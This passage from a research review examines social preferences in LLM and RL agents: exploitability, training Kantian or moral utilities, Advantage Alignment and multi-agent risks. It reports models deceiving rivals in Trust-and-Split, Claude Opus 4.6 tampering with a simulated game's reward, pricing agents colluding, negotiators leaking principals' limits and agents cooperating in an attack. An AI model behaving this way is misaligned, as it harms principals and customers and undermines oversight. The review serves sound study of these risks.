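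The contract removed most of this protection. In the public-goods version, both partners declare their earnings and split the declared total equally. If each earns 100 but only one declares it, the honest partner ends up with 50 and the other with 150. Under the Fehr-Schmidt utility, an agent that declares an amount c to a partner who declares nothing loses c/2 in money and falls behind by c, so its utility changes by

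−c/2 − α · c.

This is negative for any α of zero or more, and the guilt term doesn't apply because the agent is behind. Inequity aversion therefore can't explain why GPT-4o and o3-mini declared everything. They may have been following a rule to honour contracts.

Whether reporting honestly to a dishonest partner is a weakness depends on what we want from the agent. A partner's fraud doesn't obviously excuse one's own, and MoralSim counts every honest report as moral. But honest reporting also lets the partner collect half of the agent's earnings every month. People could complain or leave the partnership, whereas the MoralSim agents could only decide how much to report.

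Cooperation left agents worse off in other settings too. Backmann and colleagues looked at rounds of the moral games in which at least one choice would have put the agent below the survival threshold. GPT-4o mini, the most cooperative model, stayed above the threshold in 52% of those rounds, while Qwen3 stayed above it in all of them.

GPT-4o also behaved in a way that seems perverse at first. In the prisoner's dilemma about privacy, without survival risk, it respected privacy 40% of the time when its rival did and 75% of the time when its rival did not. It may have been more willing to respect privacy when doing so lost it fewer users. Suppose two AI companies compete for 100 new users. If its rival respects privacy, a company gets 50 users by doing the same and 75 by violating it, so respecting privacy loses it 25 users. If its rival violates privacy, the company gets 25 users by respecting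 it. If both violate it, a scandal shrinks the market to 60 users and each company gets 30, so respecting privacy loses the company only 5.

A persona can also make a model easier to exploit. With the altruistic personas, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 cooperated at least 75% of the time, even with a partner that always defected. At exactly 75%, the model would earn an average of $4.50 over six rounds and its partner would earn $36. If both had always defected, each would have earned $18.

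The two earlier versions were harder to exploit under the same personas. With an altruistic persona, the June 2023 version's odds of cooperating with a constant defector were about a fifth of its odds with a constant cooperator. For the November version, the fraction was more than half. The operator's prompt had not changed, so the developer's update alone was enough to make the agent more exploitable.

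These models are all old, and newer ones may defend themselves differently. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection in Affonso's games, which would protect it well from an opponent that always defects, but that is also the easiest kind of exploiter to recognise. A more careful exploiter would cooperate just often enough to keep the other player cooperating, and tests with fixed opponents don't show how a model would respond to this strategy.

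### Changing an engineered reward

A learner with an engineered social reward doesn't read persona prompts or moral stories, so nobody can alter its preference with text. Its operator can't quickly correct the preference either, because the learning algorithm uses α and β only to compute rewards during training. If the operator changes β from 0.05 to 0.1 after training, the agent's behavior stays the same until it is trained further with the new value.

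The new value may also have unwanted effects, as when strong guilt stopped Mohamed and colleagues' agents from harvesting. Each correction therefore requires a training run and new tests. An operator who finds that a persona prompt makes a language model too generous can rewrite the prompt and rerun the same games immediately, though the new prompt may not produce the intended level of generosity either.

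Selfish newcomers can also exploit a fixed guilt term. The condition that Hughes and colleagues derived for cooperation among x of N agents, β · x/N > 1, gives a rough idea of how many newcomers a group can absorb. For a group of five with an accumulated guilt weight of 2, the product is

- 2 × 4/5 = 1.6 after one selfish agent has replaced a cooperator,
- 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 after two replacements,
- 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 after three.

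With three newcomers, the remaining guilty agents would do better to defect too, but they will discover this only if they are still learning. If training has ended, they keep the habits they learned among cooperators, unless those habits already include a response to free-riders. A language model that reciprocates can stop contributing after one bad round without any change to its weights.

A designer can add an envy term so that the learner fines free-riders, but the group then bears the cost of the fines.

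Other players may also be able to deceive the learner about who is ahead. The running totals of reward that inequity-averse agents observe are correct in a simulation, but outside one, each agent might have to report its own. Suppose an agent in a group of five hides 10 apples from its total. Each guilty agent that is ahead of it then loses an extra

0.05/4 × 10 = 0.125

per step during training. This could teach the guilty agents to leave more apples for an agent that isn't poor. After training, a false total could still trigger whatever they had learned to do for poorer agents. None of the experiments described here tested this kind of deception. Agents that estimate others' rewards from what they observe, as those of Mohamed and colleagues do, would not depend on the reports, but their own errors can mislead them.

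### Who can change what?

The table compares the two kinds of agent by who has access to them, assuming the learner's training has ended and its designers have kept the training setup.

| Who | Language model | Learner with an engineered social reward |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who can only write text | Can shift its generosity with a sentence at almost no cost, but has to test the result | Can't change the preference |
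| Someone with access to the model's internals | Can add a steering vector without retraining | Can swap in another trained policy, but needs more training to create one |
| Developer or designer | Can change its default behaviour with an update, perhaps by accident | Can choose new weights, but has to retrain and test again |
| Another player, through its moves | Can exploit a model that follows a fixed rule, but gains little from one that reciprocates | Can free-ride on guilt, though an envious learner may fine it |
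| Another player, through messages or reports | Can try to supply a persona, an emotion or a moral story | Can report false rewards if the learner depends on such reports |

In the last row, alteration and exploitation are hard to separate for language models, because a model receives both its operator's instructions and another player's messages as text. A rival could therefore try to make it sad or remind it of a contract. MoralSim didn't test this because its agents couldn't communicate. Tak and colleagues warn that people could use induced emotions to manipulate a model's decisions, and they cite earlier work that found reasoning models especially susceptible to instructions hidden in other text.

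These changes also differ in how visible they are. An operator can read a persona prompt, and an auditor with access to the logs can find it later, but the other players in the game normally can't see it. A steering vector leaves nothing in the prompt, but it may show in the model's reasoning. The emotion vectors made Qwen3's written reasoning emotional, whereas with the emotion prompts the model reasoned calmly about how a frightened or sad person would choose. A vector for generosity might not leave such an obvious sign.

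The weights of an engineered reward, α and β, are easy to read in the training code but aren't visible in the trained policy. Someone who receives only the policy has to trust the designer's account of them or test the agent in play. Other players are in much the same position with both kinds of agent. They can observe what an agent has done so far, but they can't tell from this whether its operator has just changed the prompt.

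## Can an explicit social utility be trained into a language model?

Several research groups have tried to train language models to follow an explicit utility function or moral reward. They aim to combine the known objective of an engineered learner with a language model's ability to play almost any game from its written rules. If this works, designers will know the model's intended objective and can expect it to follow the same objective in new situations.

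Researchers can train the model in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning, they work out the best choice in many example games and train the model to imitate those choices. With reinforcement learning, the model learns by playing the games itself.

### From a utility function to 400 examples

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used supervised fine-tuning to make two new versions of GPT-4o. One was meant to be selfish. The other was meant to follow Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. The two utilities are

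selfish utility = own expected payoff, given what the agent believes the other player will do,

Kantian utility = (1 − κ) · selfish utility + κ · own expected payoff if the other player used the same strategy.

The weight κ is 0.5 in the training data. The Kantian formula doesn't contain the other player's payoff, so it isn't a social preference in the way inequity aversion is. But when both players are equally likely to have either role, two players with the same strategy earn the same on average. The second term therefore favours strategies that produce a large total payoff for the pair.

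All the training examples come from a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player cooperates or defects and the other sees this before choosing. The agent doesn't know which role it will have, so it states in advance what it will do if it moves first, if the other player has cooperated, and if the other player has defected. Lu and colleagues assume that the agent expects the other player to behave like people in an earlier experiment, who cooperated 33% of the time as first movers, 28% after cooperation and 11% after defection.

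In one example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator gets 34. A selfish second mover always defects, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. A selfish first mover compares

cooperating: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16,

defecting: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72,

and cooperates in the hope of a good response. Against the expected opponent, this strategy earns 51.2 on average over both roles. Against a copy of itself it earns 62, because one player always exploits the other. Its Kantian utility is the average of the two, 56.6.

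A player who also cooperates after the opponent cooperates earns slightly less against the expected opponent (49.7) but 81 against a copy. The Kantian utility of this strategy is 65.3, so the Kantian agent returns cooperation. It defects after the opponent defects, because two copies that cooperate first never reach that situation, so only the selfish part of the utility applies.

Lu and colleagues made 400 examples for each model, each with different payoffs between 0 and 100. Each example contains the rules, the worked calculation and the best strategy. In 80% of the examples, the best strategy differed from what other types of player, including altruists and inequity-averse players, would choose. This makes it harder for the model to get the answers right by learning the wrong preference.

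### Did the utilities carry over to other games?

The table compares the two tuned models with the original GPT-4o and with people. Each result is an average over six sets of payoffs per game. In this trust game, the trustee either keeps all the money or returns enough that both players get the same amount. In the ultimatum game, the proposer can offer only an equal split or one unequal split.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Selfish training | Kantian training |
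|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: returns cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: trustor invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: trustee returns money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offers equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
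| Ultimatum game: accepts unequal offer | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The models changed most in the game they trained on, where the selfish model never returned cooperation. But it cooperated every time it moved first, even when its own stated beliefs made defection the better choice. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training examples contained too many cases in which cooperating first was best.

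In the trust game, a selfish trustee should always keep the money, but the selfish model returned it more often than people did. It was also more likely to return the money when keeping it paid 90 than when keeping it paid 80, the reverse of what a selfish player would do.

Tuning made the models worse at following their utilities when responding to ultimatum offers. A rejection leaves both players with 10, so under both utilities a player should accept any offer above 10. When the offer was 15, the original GPT-4o accepted 54% of the time, the Kantian model 2% and the selfish model never. Lu and colleagues note that a Kantian player should accept any offer and propose the unequal split, yet their Kantian model always proposed the equal one.

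The paper also fits a utility to each model's choices, with an envy weight α, a guilt weight β and the Kantian weight κ. The original GPT-4o had α = 0.04, β = 0.61 and κ = 0.05. Kantian training raised κ to 0.41, close to its target of 0.5, but only lowered β to 0.44, although its target was zero. Selfish training lowered β to 0.22, about the same as the human estimate of 0.24, but raised κ to 0.17 when it should have been zero. The training therefore changed the model in roughly the intended directions but left much of the original guilt weight in place.

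People in these games had an α of 0.16, so their guilt weight was also larger than their envy weight. Language models that weigh guilt more than envy may therefore be less unusual than other estimates for humans suggest.

For the selfish utility, training may not be the best method. Without extra training, OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini hardly ever cooperated in these games but did accept ultimatum offers, which is nearly what a selfish player would do. Describing a selfish or Kantian player in GPT-4o's prompt did not work well, because the model still cooperated a lot and did not respond consistently to the payoffs.

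### Cars and prices

Lu and colleagues also tested the models on two tasks very different from the training game. One came from a study of self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. All three models answered that the car should save more lives. Their answers differed more when they were asked to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to buy such a car.

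The selfish model's average rating was 87.5 if a coworker would ride with it and 20 if a family member would. Lu and colleagues interpret this as self-interest that responds to personal stakes. But the selfish model also gave a zero for buying a car that protects its passengers when the passenger was a family member, which self-interest doesn't easily explain. The Kantian model rated the life-saving car 67 with a coworker and 66 with a family member. The original GPT-4o rated it 71 and 66, so the Kantian training changed little here.

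The other task was a pricing game between two competing firms. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm i sells

q_i = 100 · e^(8 − 4p_i) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

and earns (p_i − 1) · q_i. Two selfish firms that compete in a single round both charge 1.47. If they could agree on a price, they would charge 1.93, which raises their combined profit from 44.6 to 67.5 at their customers' expense.

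Two copies of each model played 300 rounds, with three runs per condition. One prompt told them to protect their long-run profit, which encourages collusion. The other told them to explore and pointed out that undercutting the rival increases sales. The table shows the average price over the last 20 rounds.

| Pair of models | Collusive prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
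| Selfish training | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Kantian training | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The original model charged the most under the collusive prompt. The Kantian model charged the least under both prompts. When a Kantian and a selfish model competed under the collusive prompt, both charged between 1.65 and 1.69.

Lu and colleagues consider the Kantian model's low prices consistent with favouring outcomes that could apply to everyone. The utility they trained it on, however, predicts higher prices. A Kantian firm asks what it would earn if its rival charged the same price, and the answer is highest at the monopoly price. If each firm sells a share s of the 100 possible units, two such firms will settle where

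4(p − 1) · (1 − (1 + κ)s) = 1.

This gives 1.47 for κ = 0 and 1.93 for κ = 1, which match the competitive and monopoly prices. For κ = 0.5, it gives about 1.71. The Kantian model charged less than 1.71 under both prompts, and under the competitive prompt it charged less than selfish firms would.

Low prices benefit customers, but the utility doesn't include customers' welfare. Perhaps the examples taught the model a general idea of morality that included fairness to customers. A regulator may want this, but it means the trained formula is a poor guide to what the model will do in a new task. The prompt also affected prices at least as much as the training did. Changing the prompt moved prices by 0.20 to 0.31, while the largest difference between models with the same prompt was 0.20.

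### Rewards for following a moral rule

A model can learn from the consequences of its own choices instead of imitating a solution. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) had Google's small Gemma 2 2B play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both players choose at the same time. The prompt showed the payoffs and both players' previous moves. It did not name the game, and it called the options "action1" and "action2", so that the model couldn't just repeat what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma.

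They compared four rewards:

| Reward | Value in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff |
| Utilitarian | Own payoff + other player's payoff |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting after the other player cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Selfish and deontological | Own payoff, minus 3 for defecting after the other player cooperated |

A model received −6 for any answer that was neither of the two actions. Each model trained for 1,000 episodes of a few rounds each, mostly against tit-for-tat, a program that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Some models trained against another learning model instead.

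The model learned to defect when trained with the selfish reward, and to cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent when trained with the utilitarian one. The deontological reward almost completely stopped the model from defecting against a cooperator. The model also learned to cooperate more generally, which the deontological rule doesn't require. Models trained for 500 episodes with the selfish reward could partly unlearn their selfishness in another 500 with one of the moral rewards.

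Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on the prisoner's dilemma and four other two-player games, with new labels for the actions and an opponent that moved at random. The deontological model rarely broke its rule in any game. When the opponent had defected, the model mostly defected too.

The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, regardless of the payoffs or the opponent's last move. It cooperated even in one new game, where the players had to defect to get the largest total. It had learned which action maximised the total in the prisoner's dilemma, rather than how to maximise the total in general. Similarly, Lu and colleagues' models learned to give the right answers in one game but did not reliably apply the formula behind them.

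When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" after training, the models did not adjust properly. Some prompts without payoffs, especially those that mentioned a game, produced similar patterns of choices. But the models' good results with new labels show that they learned more than which word to write.

The deontological reward is easier to apply than the utilitarian one because it requires only a record of the other player's last move. To reward the total payoff, a designer must know, or at least estimate, both players' payoffs. The deontological reward also gives the model no reason to keep cooperating with someone who always defects.

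Other work suggests that how far a moral reward generalises depends on the training game. *Pedagogical Games* reports that a model trained only on numerical games with moral rewards took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only after training on repeated public-goods games whose difficulty suited the model, not after training on two-player reciprocity games. Tennant and colleagues used a two-player reciprocity game, so their results may understate what moral rewards can do.

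Researchers can also reward a model's moral reasoning, as *MoralReason* (2025) did with written dilemmas. Training for deontological reasoning raised the model's score for that framework on unfamiliar dilemmas by 0.45 to 0.66. The method also worked for utilitarian reasoning but not for virtue ethics. These scores measure agreement with a moral framework, so they don't show whether the model would share money or resist a free-rider.

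### When models train against each other

An agent that trains against a fixed program doesn't face a partner that learns to exploit it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in two games where the players had to divide items that were worth more to one of them than to the other.

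Trust-and-Split is the most demanding of the three. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each player gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message and then states how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their demands.

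The pair does best by telling the truth and giving all the coins to the player who values them more. That player gets 100 in the round and the other gets nothing, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always demand everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

Every model, including those from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, became greedy in every game when trained to maximise its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started out earning more than greedy players do, but their emergent preference for cooperation disappeared during training. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models often told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins.

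Training on the sum of both players' rewards had the opposite effect. Two such models earned almost the maximum together, but a greedy model could easily exploit them because they were rewarded for the other player's gains even when they were behind. Up to a factor of two, the sum is a Fehr-Schmidt utility with guilt weight β = 0.5 and envy weight α = −0.5. The guilt-averse learners of Hughes and colleagues were exploitable because they had no envy term, and a summed reward makes a model even easier to exploit because its envy weight is negative.

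### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues tried to produce cooperation without this weakness by adapting Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that Duque and colleagues had developed for small neural networks.

The algorithm depends on a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better the rest of the game went for a player after an action than it would have gone on average. Piche and colleagues estimate the average by playing several games from the same random starting conditions. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces the player's own advantage A₁ at round t with

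A₁(t) + h · γ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k), with the sum over all earlier rounds k.

A₂ is the other player's advantage, γ is the discount factor and h sets the strength of the extra term. The sum measures how well the player itself has done recently. Training reinforces actions that help the other player if the player has done well, and discourages them if it has done badly.

Suppose an action costs the player 1 and helps the other player by 2, with h = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the player's advantage in the only previous round was +2, the action counts as

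−1 + 0.9 × 2 × (0.9 × 2) = +2.24,

so the player learns to be generous. If the previous advantage was −2, the same action counts as −4.24 and the player learns to avoid it. Training on the player's own reward would count it as −1 in both cases, and training on the sum would count it as +1.

The extra term in Advantage Alignment resembles inequity aversion, but it compares the player's results with the player's own expected results instead of with the other player's. The term comes from a model of how an opponent will react, so its purpose is to raise the player's own long-run earnings. A language model trained this way may cooperate entirely for strategic reasons.

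The next table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split for models based on Qwen 2.5 7B. Each figure is the mean of eight training runs with different random seeds, followed by the standard deviation across runs.

| Pair | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward vs own reward | 27.5 ± 0 | 27.5 ± 0 |
| Summed reward vs summed reward | 49.9 ± 0.1 | 49.9 ± 0.1 |
| Summed reward vs own reward | 17.5 ± 1.4 | 50.6 ± 0.3 |
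| Advantage Alignment vs Advantage Alignment | 41.6 ± 8.5 | 41.6 ± 8.5 |
| Advantage Alignment vs summed reward | 44.9 ± 6.3 | 37.1 ± 9.6 |
| Advantage Alignment vs own reward | 26.2 ± 1.4 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |

Against a greedy model, a model trained with Advantage Alignment earned almost as much as another greedy model would have. It cooperated with other models trained the same way, though less fully than the models trained on summed rewards did, and it took some advantage of unconditional cooperators.

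The results were similar in the game where players divide several kinds of items without talking. Advantage Alignment averaged 109.8 against itself, compared with 82.5 for two greedy players. It earned 82.0 against a greedy player, while a program that always cooperated earned only 68.3. But when Advantage Alignment played against the program that always cooperated, it earned 134 and the program earned 102.7. This may concern an operator who wants a model to treat trusting partners fairly.

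The average of 41.6 in Trust-and-Split also combines two kinds of outcome. Two of the eight runs ended up greedy. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. A developer could test the trained models and discard the failures, but would still have to pay for the failed runs. Each run took about 48 hours on one high-end graphics card.

Piche and colleagues also trained new models to beat a fixed opponent. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is much larger but used little reasoning in this test, a trained Qwen model began to profit after about 50 training steps. It sometimes lied about which hand beats which, for instance claiming that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. The same method worked against GPT-5 Nano, though in only one run. When the fixed opponent had trained with Advantage Alignment, the new model learned to cooperate because exploitation brought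 no gain.

This is a harder test than playing against a fixed defector because the attacker can search for weaknesses, though it may have missed some. Advantage Alignment failed on Olmo 3 7B, whose output became malformed in all three training runs with the settings used for Qwen. The method has been tested only with two players. Training requires information about how well the other player is doing, but the trained model needs only what it can see in the game.

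Without the extra term, every run ended in greedy play, even when the model also practised against its own earlier versions. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two division games.

### Social feedback without retraining

A designer can also use social outcomes to guide a language model without changing its weights. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs that controlled ten agents in Cleanup and in Gathering, a game in which agents can share apples or attack their rivals. After each attempt, the model received its program's average reward and could revise the program up to three times. In some runs, it also received four measures of social outcomes: total reward, equality, how long resources lasted, and how many agents stayed active.

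In Cleanup, the extra feedback raised Gemini's total reward per step from 1.79 to 2.75 and its equality score from 0.13 to 0.54. Claude's total rose from 1.14 to 1.37. The results in Gathering hardly changed, except that Claude's programs shared the apples more equally.

Gallego attributes the difference to the ambiguity of the reward on its own. A low reward in Cleanup may mean that too few agents are cleaning or that too many are, and these problems need opposite solutions. The apples run out early if there are too few cleaners, while having too many lowers equality because the cleaners give up a lot of reward while the others eat. With the extra feedback, the models wrote programs that changed the number of cleaners as pollution rose or fell.

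This doesn't show that the models had learned to value equality, because their instructions were always to maximise the average reward per agent. All ten agents also ran the same program, so none could free-ride by choosing a different one. The social measures helped the models find mistakes in plans they were already trying to improve.

The measures can also mislead. When Gallego told Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, it found five ways to tamper with the simulated game. Some raised the reward by as much as 59-fold and also improved the social scores.

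### Training on the Fehr-Schmidt utility

None of these experiments trained a language model on the Fehr-Schmidt utility itself, although others may have done so. Lu and colleagues came closest, because their general formula includes α and β. But they set both to zero in the training data and used inequity-averse players only to choose informative examples.

Their method would need little change. In the example with payoffs of 81, 90, 34 and 38, a player with α = β = 0.5 cooperates if the other player has cooperated, because defecting would earn it 9 more but put it 56 ahead. When it moves first, it defects, because the risk of falling 56 behind outweighs the possible gain from cooperating. It therefore behaves differently from the selfish player, who cooperates when moving first but defects if the other player has cooperated, and from the Kantian player, who cooperates in both cases.

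However, a model would learn very little about the size of the weights from one such game, because any β above 9/56, or about 0.16, leads the player to return cooperation. The examples would therefore have to include many different payoffs, so that even a small change in α or β changed the right answer in some of them. Dictator games in which a gift is worth more or less to the recipient than it costs the dictator would help the model learn β, and ultimatum offers near the rejection threshold would help it learn α.

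The real test would use games that were not part of the training. A model that has learned α = 1 and β = 0.6 should reject ultimatum offers below a third of the total. In the seven-player public-goods game, it should contribute nothing at a multiplier of 1.6. At a multiplier of 3, it should contribute fully if it expects everyone else to, because the required guilt weight (β) falls to 1 − 3/7 ≈ 0.57. A model that has only learned to be generous would contribute at both multipliers. Researchers should also train several models with different weights and check that their choices differ by the predicted amounts, since tuned models can move in the right direction and still miss their targets.

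Reinforcement learning on the same utility would raise the timing problem that Hughes and colleagues solved with their traces. In Trust-and-Split, the best plan for the pair gives one player 100 and the other nothing in every round, and the inequality evens out only over time. If the penalties applied to each round separately, a player who was equally often in either position would average

50 − 50(α + β)

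under the best plan, and

27.5 − 22.5(α + β)

if both players were greedy. Greed would therefore be better for both whenever α + β exceeds about 0.82. To avoid teaching the model to waste the coins, a designer would have to apply the penalties to running totals or to the final result.

After training, the model should also be tested against an opponent trained to exploit it, as the Advantage Alignment models were. The envy term gives it an incentive to stop giving to a greedy partner, but an experiment is needed to show whether it learns to stop early enough and whether it cooperates again when its partner does.

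## What do these preferences mean for the safety of groups of agents?

A group of agents can fail even if each agent is generous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents fail to work together although they all want the same thing. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for anyone. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as when competing sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense.

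Social preferences mainly help reduce conflict. Public-goods games, Cleanup and Harvest all model conflict in this sense, and Hammond and colleagues list inequity aversion among the dispositions that could reduce it.

Social preferences do little to prevent miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues trained two GPT-3.5 models on different driving conventions, so that one moved right to let emergency vehicles pass and the other moved left. Together, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models were already trying to let the vehicle through, and a stronger preference for doing so would not have determined which side they should choose.

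With collusion, a preference for treating other agents well can make the failure worse.

### Spending someone else's money

In a typical dictator game, the model divides money as if it were its own. A deployed agent usually acts for a principal, the person or firm it represents, so the principal pays for the agent's generosity.

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu report a guilt weight (β) of 0.67 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. A person with β = 0.24 who had $100 to divide as a dictator would keep everything, for a utility of 100 − 0.24 × 100 = 76. An agent with β = 0.67 dividing the money for her would split it evenly, giving her a utility of 50. She would be worse off by 26, even after counting her discomfort at being ahead. The very high ultimatum offers that some models recommended to their users were costly in much the same way.

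Human agents have a legal duty to be loyal to their principals. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), an agent that put its own values first and so deprived its principal of a benefit would fall short of this duty. The paper recommends training AI agents to be loyal to the principal except where that would break the law.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) studies what people consider appropriate when a language model decides on someone's behalf. Participants rated possible decisions from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate) and could earn a bonus for matching the most common answer. The ratings therefore measure what people believe the norm to be, which may differ from their own opinions.

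In one experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate each whole-pound split of £10 would be in a dictator game. For half of them, a person chose the split, and for the other half, that person had delegated the choice to a language model. Both groups rated an even split as most appropriate, but every split that gave the recipient £7 or less got a lower rating when the model chose it.

In the other experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. They considered it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than one from a person, but they considered it more appropriate to reject a model's offer of more than half, by 0.15 points for an offer of 8 out of 10. When the model was the responder, participants rated its rejections about the same as a person's, including rejections of unfair offers.

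Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people want a model to be neither ungenerous nor too generous, but don't mind it enforcing fairness. The evidence for the two limits is not clear-cut. The rating of an even split fell by 0.20 when a model made it, almost the largest drop, so participants may partly have disliked the delegation itself. In the dictator game, they rated gifts of £8 or more about the same whether a person or a model gave them. The evidence that a model can be too generous therefore comes mostly from the ultimatum game, where the model's principal would get nothing instead of 2 if an offer of 8 were rejected.

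A model's willingness to reject offers is more useful to someone designing an agent, because it suggests that the agent may refuse a bad deal on its principal's behalf. A model with an envy weight (α) near zero, such as GPT-5 mini in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, would hardly ever refuse one.

An agent can also lose its principal's money by revealing too much. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models that negotiated for a simulated principal over matters such as refunds and bills. In 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model, they revealed the worst terms their principal would accept. In a test with a simple rule-based agent, one such sentence erased everything the agent had gained by negotiating. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% breached at least one duty to the principal, so counting agreements alone would overstate the models' success.

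*Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a rental negotiation in which GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget. The answer was honest and helpful to the other side. We can't tell from such cases whether the model cared about the other party or just answered questions out of habit. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbots don't face this conflict between helping their user and helping the person they're talking to, because the two are the same person.

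### When cooperation harms outsiders

Because the Fehr-Schmidt utility includes only the players' payoffs, an agent that follows it in a market may be considerate to its competitor but ignore their customers.

In the pricing game used by Lu and colleagues, two firms earn the most together if both charge 1.93, which gives each a profit of about 33.7. A selfish firm would then cut its price to about 1.66, raising its profit to 41.3 and lowering its rival's to 19.8. The firm gains 7.6 but ends up almost 22 ahead, so a guilt weight (β) above about 0.35 is enough to deter the cut. Smaller cuts take a higher β to deter. For a very small cut, the firm gains about as much as its rival loses, so its lead grows by twice its gain. A β above 0.5 therefore deters every price cut, even in a single round, where the rival can't retaliate.

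GPT-4o's estimated guilt parameter, β, is above 0.5, and GPT-4o charged the highest prices of Lu and colleagues' three models when the prompt encouraged collusion. This doesn't show that guilt was the reason, since the prompt also included an instruction to protect long-run profit. Guilt by itself wouldn't raise prices in a competitive market either, because a firm that raised its price alone would earn less and fall behind its rivals.

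Making a model less generous doesn't ensure that it will compete, because selfish agents can collude too. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had agents based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly. Two agents told to maximise profit over a long horizon charged 22% more than the competitive price, while two with a short horizon charged roughly the competitive price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues, who inserted worries about a price war into agents' reasoning and found that their prices rose. Fear of retaliation, which can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, sustains high prices here.

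Much simpler software may already have had this effect. Hammond and colleagues report that profit margins rose by 28% in German petrol markets with two competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms.

Hammond and colleagues also warn that some methods for making AI safe depend on AI systems not cooperating with each other, for instance when one system checks another's work. A lenient checker would be a serious problem, even if it seemed kind in a dictator game. Agents can also act together against an outsider. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in which about 700 agents took part, although they were meant to be isolated from one another.

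The standard games can't distinguish an agent that cares about everyone affected from one that cares only about its partners, because the payoffs affect only the players. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a more informative test. It offers competing agents a secret tool for collusion, tells them that using it is unfair to the others, and compares their choices with those of agents offered a fair tool. A test like this would usefully supplement the dictator game for any agent that will work alongside others.

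### Copies and strangers

Many experiments put copies of one model in a group. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument for cooperating with copies even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If the other player is similar enough, an agent can expect it to make the same choice, so cooperating is evidence that both will cooperate. The argument weakens as the players become less similar. The Claude agents in OpenHarvest instead stopped holding back because they expected their copies to take the apples.

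A cooperative disposition also has to survive competition in a mixed population. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four one-shot dilemmas against each other in every combination. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a public-goods game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower price earns a bonus. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points.

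Five of the models almost always defected, and only the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most games. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, GPT-4o averaged −0.13 and the others between 0.09 and 0.14. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. GPT-4o disappeared from the population, and the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

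Principals could cause the same change by choosing whichever agent earns them the most. Hammond and colleagues think changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help if self-interested companies develop the agents independently. This is a particular problem for engineered social rewards, because each company would have to add a reward term that might leave its own customers worse off.

But differences between agents can also break up a cartel. Keppo and colleagues varied the agents in their market and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level:

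| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two with long horizons | 22% |
| One with a long horizon, one with a short horizon | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one older type of learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both with long horizons | 21% |
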